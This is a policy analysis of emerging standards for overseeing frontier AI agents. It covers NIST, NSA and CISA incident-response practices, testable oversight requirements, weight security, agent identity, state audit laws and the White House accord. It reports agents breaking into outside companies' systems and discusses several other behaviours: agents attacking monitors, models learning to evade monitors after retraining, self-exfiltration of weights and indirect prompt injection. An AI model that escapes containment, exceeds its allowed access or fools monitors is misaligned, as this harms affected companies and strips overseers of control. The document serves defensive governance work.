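| **Prepare:** 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness. | Written limits for each task, a policy for defined scenarios, drills, a channel for reports from outsiders, a risk assessment before work starts | Single-use infrastructure and a strict list of approved addresses "where possible"; "good engineering practices"; leaders satisfied with the risk | How fast operators must be able to stop an agent, and how often they hold drills |
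| **Detect:** 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure monitors. | A stated boundary for each agent; monitors on the model, its harness (the software around it), the host computer and the network; no access for agents to monitors or logs | What counts as unexpected | The share of breaches that monitors may miss, and the longest delay before an alert |
| **Respond:** 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Time-stamped logs that resist tampering, human checks of key facts, cancelled credentials, automatic shutdown | Keeping weights and environments as far as the investigation needs them; pausing "similar" agents | How long to keep logs, and how fast the shutdown must be |
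| **Recover:** 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. | A rebuild from verified copies, tests of the monitors and stop mechanisms, a written decision | Recovery that does not reinforce the unwanted behaviour | How many repeats of the incident the new controls must catch |
| **Report:** 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Notice to parties whose systems an agent compromised | Public details where appropriate and as early as feasible | How many days the operator has to give notice |

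Most of the checkable items are at level 3 on the four-level scale from the testing example, because they name specific acts and records, and none is at level 4. They are much more specific than the NIST framework's subcategories on oversight and deactivation.

The words "where possible" weaken two of the most useful controls. An operator whose agents need to browse the web can decide that a strict list of addresses isn't possible, give them access to the whole internet, and still claim to follow the practice. Deleting the words would forbid some legitimate research, so drafters could instead require the operator to record each exception, the reason for it and who approved it. An assessor could then at least review the decision.

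The agencies also advise operators to design their security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points. This is sound advice, but an assessor cannot check whether an operator has followed it. A drafter could turn it into a requirement for two independent barriers between an agent and the internet, which an assessor could test by switching off one and checking whether the other holds.

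The lack of deadlines already has practical consequences. According to TechRadar's contributor, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its model had broken into three companies. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Such an organisation would have six days to save the earliest evidence if it learned of a breach on day 84, and would already have lost that evidence if it learned after four months.

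The agencies' list of areas for future work includes severity scores and the use of AI systems to attack the controls around critical systems. They tell each organisation to score its incidents, and add that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, but they don't supply a common scale. Until they do, one company can rate an event 2 out of 5 and decide that the heavier practices don't apply, while a competitor rates the same event 4. For now, the agencies advise using AI attackers only where actions outside the intended scope couldn't harm critical systems, which leaves open how to test the controls that matter most. NIST may also address the training and evaluation of agents in later phases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

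### Rewriting "human oversight" as five requirements

Suppose a developer leaves 200 agents running over a 48-hour weekend to look for flaws in a copy of a company's network, and each agent acts every two seconds. The table rewrites "ensure meaningful human oversight" for this case. It builds on the October practices, but the wording and all figures are invented.

| Question | Requirement | Assessor's check |
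|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the agents? | A named person is on duty throughout and can stop every agent without asking for approval. The stop takes effect within 60 seconds. | Order a drill at an unannounced hour and time it. |
| What may they reach? | Only addresses on a list approved before the run, through a monitored gateway. Every exception has a written reason and an end date. No agent holds a password or key that works outside the test. | Try 20 unlisted addresses from inside the test environment, and try the agents' keys on outside systems that the operator owns. |
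| What does the operator record? | Every action, blocked request and piece of written reasoning, with the time, in a store that agents can't change. The operator keeps the records for 12 months. | Choose one agent and one hour, and reconstruct what it did. |
| What triggers a shutdown? | An agent reaches an unlisted address, touches a decoy, or tries to alter a monitor or log; or a monitor is silent for 30 seconds. Affected agents stop automatically, and similar agents pause. | Set off each trigger on purpose. |
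| What must the operator show before work resumes? | The cause, the repair, working monitors and stop mechanisms, and 59 varied attempts at the same breach, all of them blocked. A senior manager from outside the project approves the restart. | Read the file and repeat a sample of the attempts. |

Different people should decide when to stop an AI system and when to restart it. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Their involvement makes sense for a restart, when there is time to weigh the risk, but if a stop also needed an executive's approval, the person on duty at 3 a.m. would have to find one first. In a delay of just 60 seconds, 200 agents averaging one action every two seconds would take 6,000 actions. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react,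 according to MeriTalk, so automatic triggers have to act first, and the person on duty deals with whatever they miss.

Assessors have to test what agents can reach, because the actual setup can differ from the plan. In Anthropic's incidents, according to TechRadar's contributor, the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. An assessor who read only the test plan would have concluded that the machines were isolated.

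Complete records conflict with privacy. An agent's log may contain customer data, passwords or working instructions for an attack. NIST's workshop participants recognised this tension, and National Law Review advises that, before an incident happens, companies reconcile the new advice with their rules on deleting personal data. The requirement could let the operator store sensitive parts of the log separately and limit who may open them, as long as an investigator can still obtain them.

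Triggers have to catch breaches without constantly stopping the work. The agencies recommend "canaries", decoys such as a fake password that no legitimate task would use, so an agent that touches one has almost certainly gone outside its task. A vaguer trigger such as "unusual behaviour" is more likely to give false alarms. If it gave one per 1,000 hours of an agent's work, the 200 agents would set off about ten in a weekend, and tired staff might switch it off. The Vanguard USA lists unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or show tampering as the agencies' grounds for a shutdown. An assessor can easily recognise a broken monitor, but "unintended activity" needs examples like those in the table.

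As in the capability tests, 59 failed attempts in a row show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% would get past the controls. The agencies suggest replaying the recorded incident, which shows whether the controls would have caught that exact sequence of actions. But an agent rarely repeats a sequence exactly, so the attempts should vary it. The 5% limit is of little use unless the attempts resemble what the agent might really try.

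These five requirements still don't show how much the people on duty see. The 200 agents take about 17 million actions over the weekend. A reviewer reading one action every ten seconds would cover 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take about 6,000 working days. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that the volume of data had led companies to rely almost entirely on other AI systems for this monitoring. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

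A standard can assign AI monitors to read everything, and people to read every alert and a random sample of the rest. The sample will almost never include a rare breach, such as ten bad actions among 17 million, but it can reveal common faults. To find out what the monitors miss, the operator could plant 100 known violations and report how many the monitors catch. The operator should plant them without telling the staff, because that also tests whether anyone reads the alerts.

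### Protecting model weights and data centres

The October practices single out two ways an agent could escape its operator's control: copying the model's weights, and running the model where nobody monitors it. Security specialists disagree about how likely this is. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Tait, a former specialist at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He sees no chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run "in the wild", because they need machines that exist only in data centres. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, had claimed that a frontier model would copy itself to thousands of computers.

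Tait's point about hardware is persuasive for home computers and ordinary office servers, but the developer's own data centre has the right machines, and so does a foreign government that steals the weights. His argument is therefore a good reason to concentrate protection on the data centre and on preventing theft by foreign governments.

NIST began to address them in July 2026 with SP 800-239, a draft on the security of AI data centres. According to Mondaq, it describes the parts of these centres, compares them with the older supercomputing centres that NIST guidance already covers, and identifies threats that ordinary office security may miss. For example, when a developer trains one model at several sites, attackers can intercept the traffic between them. The draft's remedies include close monitoring of the gateway through which requests reach the model, hardware that can prove it hasn't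 been altered, and human approval before a model goes into production.

NIST treats security as a responsibility shared by the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, but its draft concentrates on the operator. The draft leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to a related project, although it lists insiders and suppliers as threats. A site could follow all of the draft's advice and still give an unvetted contractor physical access to the servers. The draft is meant to prepare for later guidelines, and much of its language, such as advice to monitor the gateway "rigorously", is still at level 1.

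A security requirement can be more precise if it specifies the attacker to be stopped. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights on this basis. The first should stop amateurs, and the fifth should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A standard could tie capability thresholds to these levels. For instance, it could require a developer to reach the third level before it finishes training a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. This would fix the weakness of ETSI's single baseline for all AI systems. Compliance with the highest levels would still be hard to prove, because no assessor can stage a realistic attack by a foreign intelligence service. The assessor would have to check a list of measures and trust that together they provide the claimed level of security.

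### Giving agents their own identities

It is hard to stop one agent and cancel its access if it shares a password with 199 others. On 27 October NIST published ten tenets for agent identity, the design principles mentioned earlier. According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to cancel. People should be involved when the stakes rise, and the agent's actions should be recorded in a way it can't alter.

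The tenets also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it attempts. This protects against a "confused deputy", a program with legitimate access that an attacker tricks into misusing it. Suppose an assistant has access to all of a company's salary files, and a junior employee asks it for a colleague's pay. If the model controls whether to answer, a cleverly worded request may get the figure released. According to NIST, "guardrails alone are insufficient." Separate software that checks the employee's own access rights will block the file however the request is worded.

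An assessor can easily check that each agent has its own identity, but "when the stakes rise" is as vague as "meaningful oversight" was. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology can't satisfy every tenet, so a standard that made all ten compulsory now would include requirements that no available product can meet.

NIST wrote the tenets for enterprise and consumer use, while the October practices are mainly for organisations that train and test agents. TechRadar's contributor complains that the monitoring layers in the practices leave out identity, meaning the keys, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act in other people's systems. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in wider duties, but he is right about the gap. If an agent enters an organisation's systems uninvited, the organisation may have only its own access logs to show what happened. Drafters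 could close much of the gap by also applying the tenets on separate, temporary credentials to test agents.

### What industry told NIST

NIST had asked for views on agent security before most of these texts existed. In March 2026 it received more than 80 substantive comments, which Wallsten and Oh Lam summarise. The most common request was to extend existing frameworks to cover agents rather than build a parallel set. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and several trade associations took this position. Commenters also widely agreed that agents differ from both ordinary software and chatbots because they act over many steps with delegated authority.

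Commenters also agreed on the main defences. The threat they named most often was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Several cited research in which adaptive attacks beat the models' own defences more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others therefore wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model, where injected instructions can't override them. Limited access and isolated environments were the most popular controls.

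They disagreed once a choice would favour someone's product or budget:

- **Identity:** Okta, GoDaddy, the OpenID Foundation and others proposed different designs. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the winner would gain a lasting advantage, because everyone else would have to build to its design.
- **Isolation:** Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, wanted separate virtual machines. It considered containers, a lighter form of isolation, too weak because they share the core of the host's operating system.
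- **Detail:** Trade associations wanted voluntary guidance that prescribes little, although the requests that recurred most across all the comments were concrete ones, such as standard assessments and credentials limited to an agent's task.
- **Size:** ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written for companies with enormous computing resources would shut out small ones.
- **Reliability:** Princeton researchers argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, which today's agents do not.

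The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of comments suggests, since many came from companies that sell identity services, monitoring or isolation and would gain from a standard that calls for them. They also wrote in March, before the summer's incidents. Still, competitors with different products agreed on a barrier outside the model, which is good evidence that the idea doesn't just serve one company's interests. Drafters can also be specific here without favoring one product, by requiring that the barrier exist and withstand attack while leaving its design open.

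### The revision of NIST's incident guide

NIST has largely followed the advice to extend what it has. On 2 November it published IR 8621, a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The work goes back to the AI Action Plan, in which the White House called for adding AI incidents to "existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

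The main text to change is SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to computer security incidents. In a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that every phase of the guide's response cycle, from preparation to post-incident review, needs rethinking when the asset is a model or an agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* gives examples from the report. Responders usually contain an attack by disconnecting the infected computer, but an agent may still be able to act through other tools and online services. Investigators usually try to reproduce what happened, but a model may respond differently the second time.

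Besides revising this guide, NIST plans to look at its guidance on logs. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) adds that the agency will explore new resources for model developers and try to clarify the responsibilities of developers, companies that deploy models, and users. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority about a particular event. The new guide will need this distinction because a company might otherwise think that a talk at a conference has met its duty to report.

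MeriTalk found no deadlines in the plan. The misuse guidelines have been in draft for more than two years, so a developer shouldn't wait for the revised guide before writing its own shutdown rules.

### Whether ordinary cybersecurity standards are nearly enough

Several experienced security specialists believe that existing standards are adequate. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, told Johnson in September that companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect odd behaviour, with some loss of speed and capability, as in any other security work. Some of the other specialists were arguing mainly against predictions of an AI takeover. They could be right that those predictions are weak, but the existing standards could still have gaps.

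The October practices support Hartman's side. Of the ten technical controls under the first practice, eight cite NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework and a ninth cites SP 800-61. The tenth, that operators should give agents clear instructions, has no reference. The summer's incidents are also consistent with Hartman's view. Security experts told CyberScoop, Johnson's outlet, that the test environments lacked basic technical controls and independent monitoring, and Anthropic mainly blamed operational mistakes. A company that had strictly followed the existing advice would probably have avoided many of these incidents. If a company ignored that advice, a new standard would only have made the omission easier to see.

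Other parts of the October text have no close equivalent in ordinary security. The agencies warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it. Investigators also need to ask whether other copies of the agent are likely to do the same thing for the same reason. A model, unlike a server, can learn from the way it is repaired. If a developer trains it by penalising every breach that a monitor catches, it may stop attempting breaches, or it may learn to attempt only those that the monitor misses. The agencies therefore advise developers to design recovery so that it neither reinforces the unwanted behaviour nor makes it harder to detect, but nobody has yet turned that into a test an assessor could run.

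Drafters can therefore take most of the controls from existing cybersecurity standards and focus on adding the missing numbers. The new text can be short. It needs to define a control incident, set rules for testing AI monitors, provide a way to decide which agents are similar enough to pause, and set conditions for retraining a model after an incident. For now, the retraining conditions should remain a principle, but the standard should require developers to record what they changed and how the model behaved afterwards.

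## Giving voluntary guidance effect and keeping it current

NIST, the NSA and CISA can't fine a developer for ignoring their October practices, but the developer could still lose a contract or a lawsuit if a customer, a legislature or a court adopts them. Voluntary guidance usually gains force when someone other than its author adopts it. It can keep that force after it has gone out of date, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how and when it will change.

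### Routes from guidance to obligation

A government department or a bank can refuse to buy AI services from any company that doesn't follow a named standard. A supplier that signs a contract on those terms has a contractual duty to the customer to follow the standard. Certification often spreads the same way, because customers that can't inspect a supplier themselves ask for a certificate.

Legislators can give a voluntary standard legal effect by referring to it in a statute. Under the Texas AI act of 2025, a company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another recognised framework. Because the act refers to the most recent version, NIST can change what the defence requires by revising the profile. A reference to a dated edition would avoid this, but the old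 text would then apply until the legislature amended the act.

In an American negligence case, a lawyer can offer a published standard as evidence of reasonable care, but courts don't have to treat it as conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners carried radios then, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt new equipment.

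California took a similar approach in SB 813, a September 2026 law on outside assessment of AI. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The March 2025 version of the bill would instead have granted developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes. Developers would then have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

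A company can also bind itself through a public commitment. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes. If the developer promises in its framework to notify, within three days, the owner of any system its AI agents enter, that promise becomes a legal duty.

### How NIST SP 800-53 became a contract condition

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. It began as guidance and became a condition of federal business in five steps:

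1. In 2002 Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act. It made agencies responsible for the security of their systems, including those that contractors run for them, and told NIST to write the standards.
2. In 2005 NIST published the first edition of SP 800-53.
3. In 2006 the Commerce Department issued FIPS 200, a short mandatory standard. It required agencies to meet minimum security requirements by selecting controls from SP 800-53.
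4. In 2011 the White House budget office set up FedRAMP, a programme for cloud services. A company that wanted agencies as customers had to implement a set of the SP 800-53 controls and have an independent assessor check them.
5. Agencies wrote these conditions into their contracts. Mondaq reports that contractors now have to implement SP 800-53 under federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP. A contractor that falsely claims to have done so can face a fraud case.

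SP 800-53 also deliberately leaves some values unspecified. One control requires an organisation to install security updates within a period it defines, which FedRAMP set at 30 days. This let NIST write the durable part of the requirement and leave the number to the purchaser. A purchaser could also set numbers for the October practices, for example by buying only from developers that can stop all their agents within 60 seconds and report a breach within 72 hours (both figures are invented).

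Mondaq expects agencies may eventually put the final version of SP 800-239, NIST's draft on AI data centres, into contracts too. But FedRAMP covers only the cloud service that an agency buys. A developer may train its next model on separate machines, which the contract won't cover unless the purchaser names them. Congress also made agencies responsible for their information systems, but it has not made anyone responsible for the safety of frontier models, so AI guidance lacks that first step.

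### Standards and outside checks in recent laws

The table compares the main legal texts with the White House accord of September 2026. The American penalties it lists are from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Text | Use of standards or outside checks | Starts | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers explain how they incorporate standards | January 2026 | Fines up to $1 million |
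| California SB 813 | The state writes criteria for expert verifiers | Criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody has to hire a verifier |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors join a public registry | January 2029 | Unregistered auditors can't sell covered audits |
| Illinois SB 315 | An outsider audits large developers every year | January 2028 | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Providers follow the code or show compliance another way | Enforcement since August 2026 | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
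| White House accord | Signatories work with an outside auditor or evaluator | September 2026 | None |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but doesn't require it to follow any of them. The more specific a standard is, the more a developer commits itself to by adopting it. Nobody could show that a developer had broken a promise to take account of relevant NIST guidance, but an investigator could check whether it had kept a promise to limit agents to a list of approved addresses, as the October practices recommend.

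Illinois added the audit, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying and note-taking. The audit report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

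The auditor mainly assesses whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports. The law requires the developer to follow its own framework but does not require that framework to set a sensible threshold. A developer that set its threshold far too high could therefore receive a clean report if it followed its procedures.

California's laws of September 2026 concern the auditors. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. AB 1405 bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits from January 2029 and sets rules on auditors' independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).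 The first Illinois audits will therefore start on the day California's criteria are due and a year before its auditor registry has to open.

The state laws also set deadlines, which the October practices lack. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California. But the definition is narrow: it covers harm on a catastrophic scale, theft of weights or loss of control that injures someone, and deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. It would probably exclude a break-in by an agent to another company's server that injured no one, unless the agent had deceived its developer. Many of the incidents in the summer of 2026 may therefore not have been reportable under such a law.

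Federal guidance could still gain force in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly told the state's emergency agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Latham & Watkins explain that a developer can then comply with the federal text instead. The October practices set no deadline, so they would be hard to treat as equivalent to a 72-hour rule. Adding one would allow them to gain force through state law without action by Congress.

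The penalties differ greatly in size. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also demand documents, have independent experts test a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are a few months old. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

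### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

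The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so each company still decides what its controls should do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or test method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

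Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as telling companies to police themselves. That is fair, but outsiders can at least check whether a signatory has appointed an auditor and a board committee. The promises could also have some legal effect in California, where a frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A signatory that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor for such risks could break that law. The accord also leaves open whether its steps will later become laws or regulations.

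### ARI's proposal for binding standards

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to go much further. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them in the past two years. The first claim fits the three American state laws but is too broad. The EU AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, and Anthropic's chief executive called in June 2026 for the government to block releases that miss high safety standards.

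ARI's plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a framework on weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle, and could raise the required margin of safety but not lower it.

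Government examiners would check both compliance (whether the developer follows its framework) and adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). Private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy. Senior officials could halt a dangerous activity immediately, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

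ARI's best argument is that the government already intervenes in model releases without such a law. According to ARI, the administration effectively restricted one group of Anthropic's models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back another model, without published criteria. If officials are going to stop releases anyway, developers and the public would be better off knowing the criteria.

Opponents doubt that a regulator can know enough. The California Chamber of Commerce made this objection to an earlier version of SB 813, which would have created a seven-member standards commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the Chamber's argument that standards organisations bring together thousands of experts over many years, and that seven people could not match them across every field that uses AI. The objection has less force against ARI's plan,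 which covers only a handful of developers and five subjects and would draw on NIST's testing centre. It still applies to staffing, because the government would have to hire examiners away from the companies they examine.

Others reject binding federal standards in principle. A machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a March plan that would create no new regulatory bodies and would have federal law override state AI laws. S. 3952, a bill before the U.S. Congress, has a title on voluntary AI standards. A respectable argument for this position is the one Schuett and colleagues make about detailed rules in general: a government that sets requirements while the science is young may set the wrong ones.

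Two details of the plan make that risk worse. ARI would stop development or deployment while experts dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, and in a young science such disputes could last for months. The rule against lowering safety margins also assumes that the regulator can measure them. Suppose the regulator requires a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests, then finds that a 95% filter combined with identity checks protects the public better. ARI would allow the change in principle, but the regulator would have to prove that the overall margin had not fallen, and current methods can rarely show that.

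### What a certificate or an audit proves

A self-assessment shows little more than that the company made a claim, though others can later hold the company to it. A certificate shows that an outsider found the required management system within the stated scope. An audit can show more, depending on what question the auditor had to answer and how likely the auditor was to detect any faults.

Suppose one developer in five seriously breaks its own framework. If an auditor detects 80% of such breaches and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers the chance of a breach from 20% to about 5%. If the auditor detects only 20%, a clean report lowers it to about 17%, which hardly justifies the fee. A reader of the report can't tell which kind of auditor wrote it, so the auditor's detection rate needs testing too. A regulator could do this by having a second team repeat a sample of the work,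 as ARI proposes.

Few people are qualified to audit AI safety. Latham & Watkins expects a small pool of candidates for the Illinois audits, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Trade associations opposing an audit bill called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes. They had a reason to exaggerate, but ARI, which wants more regulation, also concludes that no healthy market of private verifiers exists. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have required licensed verifiers to judge adequacy as well as compliance twice a year, which would have needed even scarcer skills.

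The best evidence on whether audits change conduct comes from pollution regulation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

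In Illinois the developer will choose and pay its auditor. The ban on fees that depend on the result helps, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. ARI's plan is closer to the Gujarat reform. Fees would be paid through a government-run fund, and in the plan's last phase the government would assign one verifier.

The evidence is weaker for management-system standards. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared Californian companies that adopted the ISO 9001 quality standard with similar companies that didn't. The adopters grew faster and were slightly more likely to report no injuries, but their average injury costs didn't change. Companies that choose to adopt a standard may also differ from those that don't in ways that a comparison can't account for.

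Neither study involved AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, the Illinois audits haven't begun, and companies disclose AI incidents unevenly, so we have little basis yet for claiming that adopting an AI standard reduces harm. A regulator could start collecting evidence by recording which practices a developer had in place before each reported incident.

### How far models move while a text is in preparation

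One common measure of progress is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. Growth over any period follows from

*growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)*

If a text takes two years to write, the length of tasks models can handle would double six times in that period, so models at publication would handle tasks 64 (2⁶) times as long as when drafting began. If models could do one working day's work at the start, they could do about three months' work by publication. The last column below uses a doubling time of seven months, which METR measured over 2019–2025 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

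| Period | Example | Growth at four months | Growth at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | October practices, from workshop to publication | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 10 months | Drafting of the EU code | 5.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 18 months | NIST framework | 23-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 24 months | A two-year text | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 36 months | ISO's limit before an extension | 512-fold | 35-fold |
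| 60 months | Usual gap between ISO reviews | 33,000-fold | 380-fold |

The figure of 33,000 mainly shows that nobody should extend the trend that far. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the recent pace is uncertain. A model that handles tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. But even at the slower trend, a list of tests would be out of date before a two-year process was complete.

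The same arithmetic gives the useful life of a test:

*useful life = months per doubling × log₂(longest task in the test ÷ longest task models manage now)*

If models can complete tasks that take a person ten hours, and the hardest task in a test takes a person 40 hours, the test will remain useful for two doublings of task length, or eight months on the faster trend. To remain useful for two years, it would need a task of 640 hours, or 16 working weeks, which few evaluators could run even once. A standard that names particular tests therefore has to replace them far more often than it updates its other requirements.

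### Ways of keeping a text current

Drafters can keep tests and figures in an annex, apart from the lasting duties in the main text. This saves time only if the annex has its own procedure for updates, faster than the ballots required for a new standard. A faster procedure gives more power to whoever controls the annex, so the publisher should still hold a short consultation and explain each change.

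Fixed review dates are easy to enforce because anyone can see when a publisher has missed one, but they are also easily dropped in negotiation. The June 2026 version of the SB 813 bill required a review of its standards at least once a year. The final law requires the agency to review its criteria "regularly", which sets no deadline for it to miss. Even a yearly review can be slow. A danger that appears just after one review may not be considered for a year, and if redrafting then takes six months, models will have gone through four and a half doublings on the faster trend before the guidance is updated.

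A trigger lets reviewers start work when a named event occurs, without waiting for the next review. The event could be a model scoring 80% on the hardest test, or two developers reporting an incident that the text doesn't cover. If redrafting still takes six months, models go through only one and a half doublings in that time. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe any criteria that trigger updates to their own frameworks. But somebody has to notice the event, and developers see most of the signs first. ARI proposes that developers file quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, and report any major change within four business days. Incident triggers are also limited because the harm may come before the revision.

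An expiry clause forces a decision, because the text lapses unless somebody renews it. ARI's nine-year limit would make Congress reconsider the whole scheme, but it is far too long to keep technical content current. A short expiry is risky for guidance, because a company that dislikes a requirement only has to delay the replacement until the old text lapses.

These methods work better together. One possible arrangement, with invented periods, is:

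- The publisher reviews the main text every three years.
- Each annex of tests and figures has a 12-month term. If no replacement is ready, the old annex stays in force and the publisher has 30 days to explain the delay.
- A named panel has 30 days to decide whether a reported event requires an earlier change.

### Signs that an update has failed

The easiest failure to spot is guidance that stays in draft, as AI 800-1 has so far. A purchaser that cited such a draft in a contract would be relying on advice its publisher might still withdraw.

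It is also a bad sign if nobody cites the guidance. SB 53 makes this easier to check, because large developers have to publish frameworks that describe how they incorporate standards. A standards body can count how many of these frameworks cite its document, and how many adopt a specific requirement from it. Some guidance goes uncited because it is confidential, which also keeps auditors from comparing a company's conduct with it. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to release the voluntary framework behind his executive order of 2 June, under which the government reviews new frontier models.

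Political revisions are harder to identify, since governments are entitled to change policy. A fair test is whether the publisher can point to an incident, a test result or a research finding that prompted the change. The planned deletions from NIST's framework, on subjects such as diversity and climate change, fail this test. The June order is a less clear case, because the administration was responding to more capable models. However, PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes how the order also brought back much of what Trump had revoked about 17 months earlier. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told reporters that the administration had found a need to redo something it "hastily dismantled", according to Newsday. A developer that had closed its government-testing team after the revocation would have needed to rebuild it after the June order.
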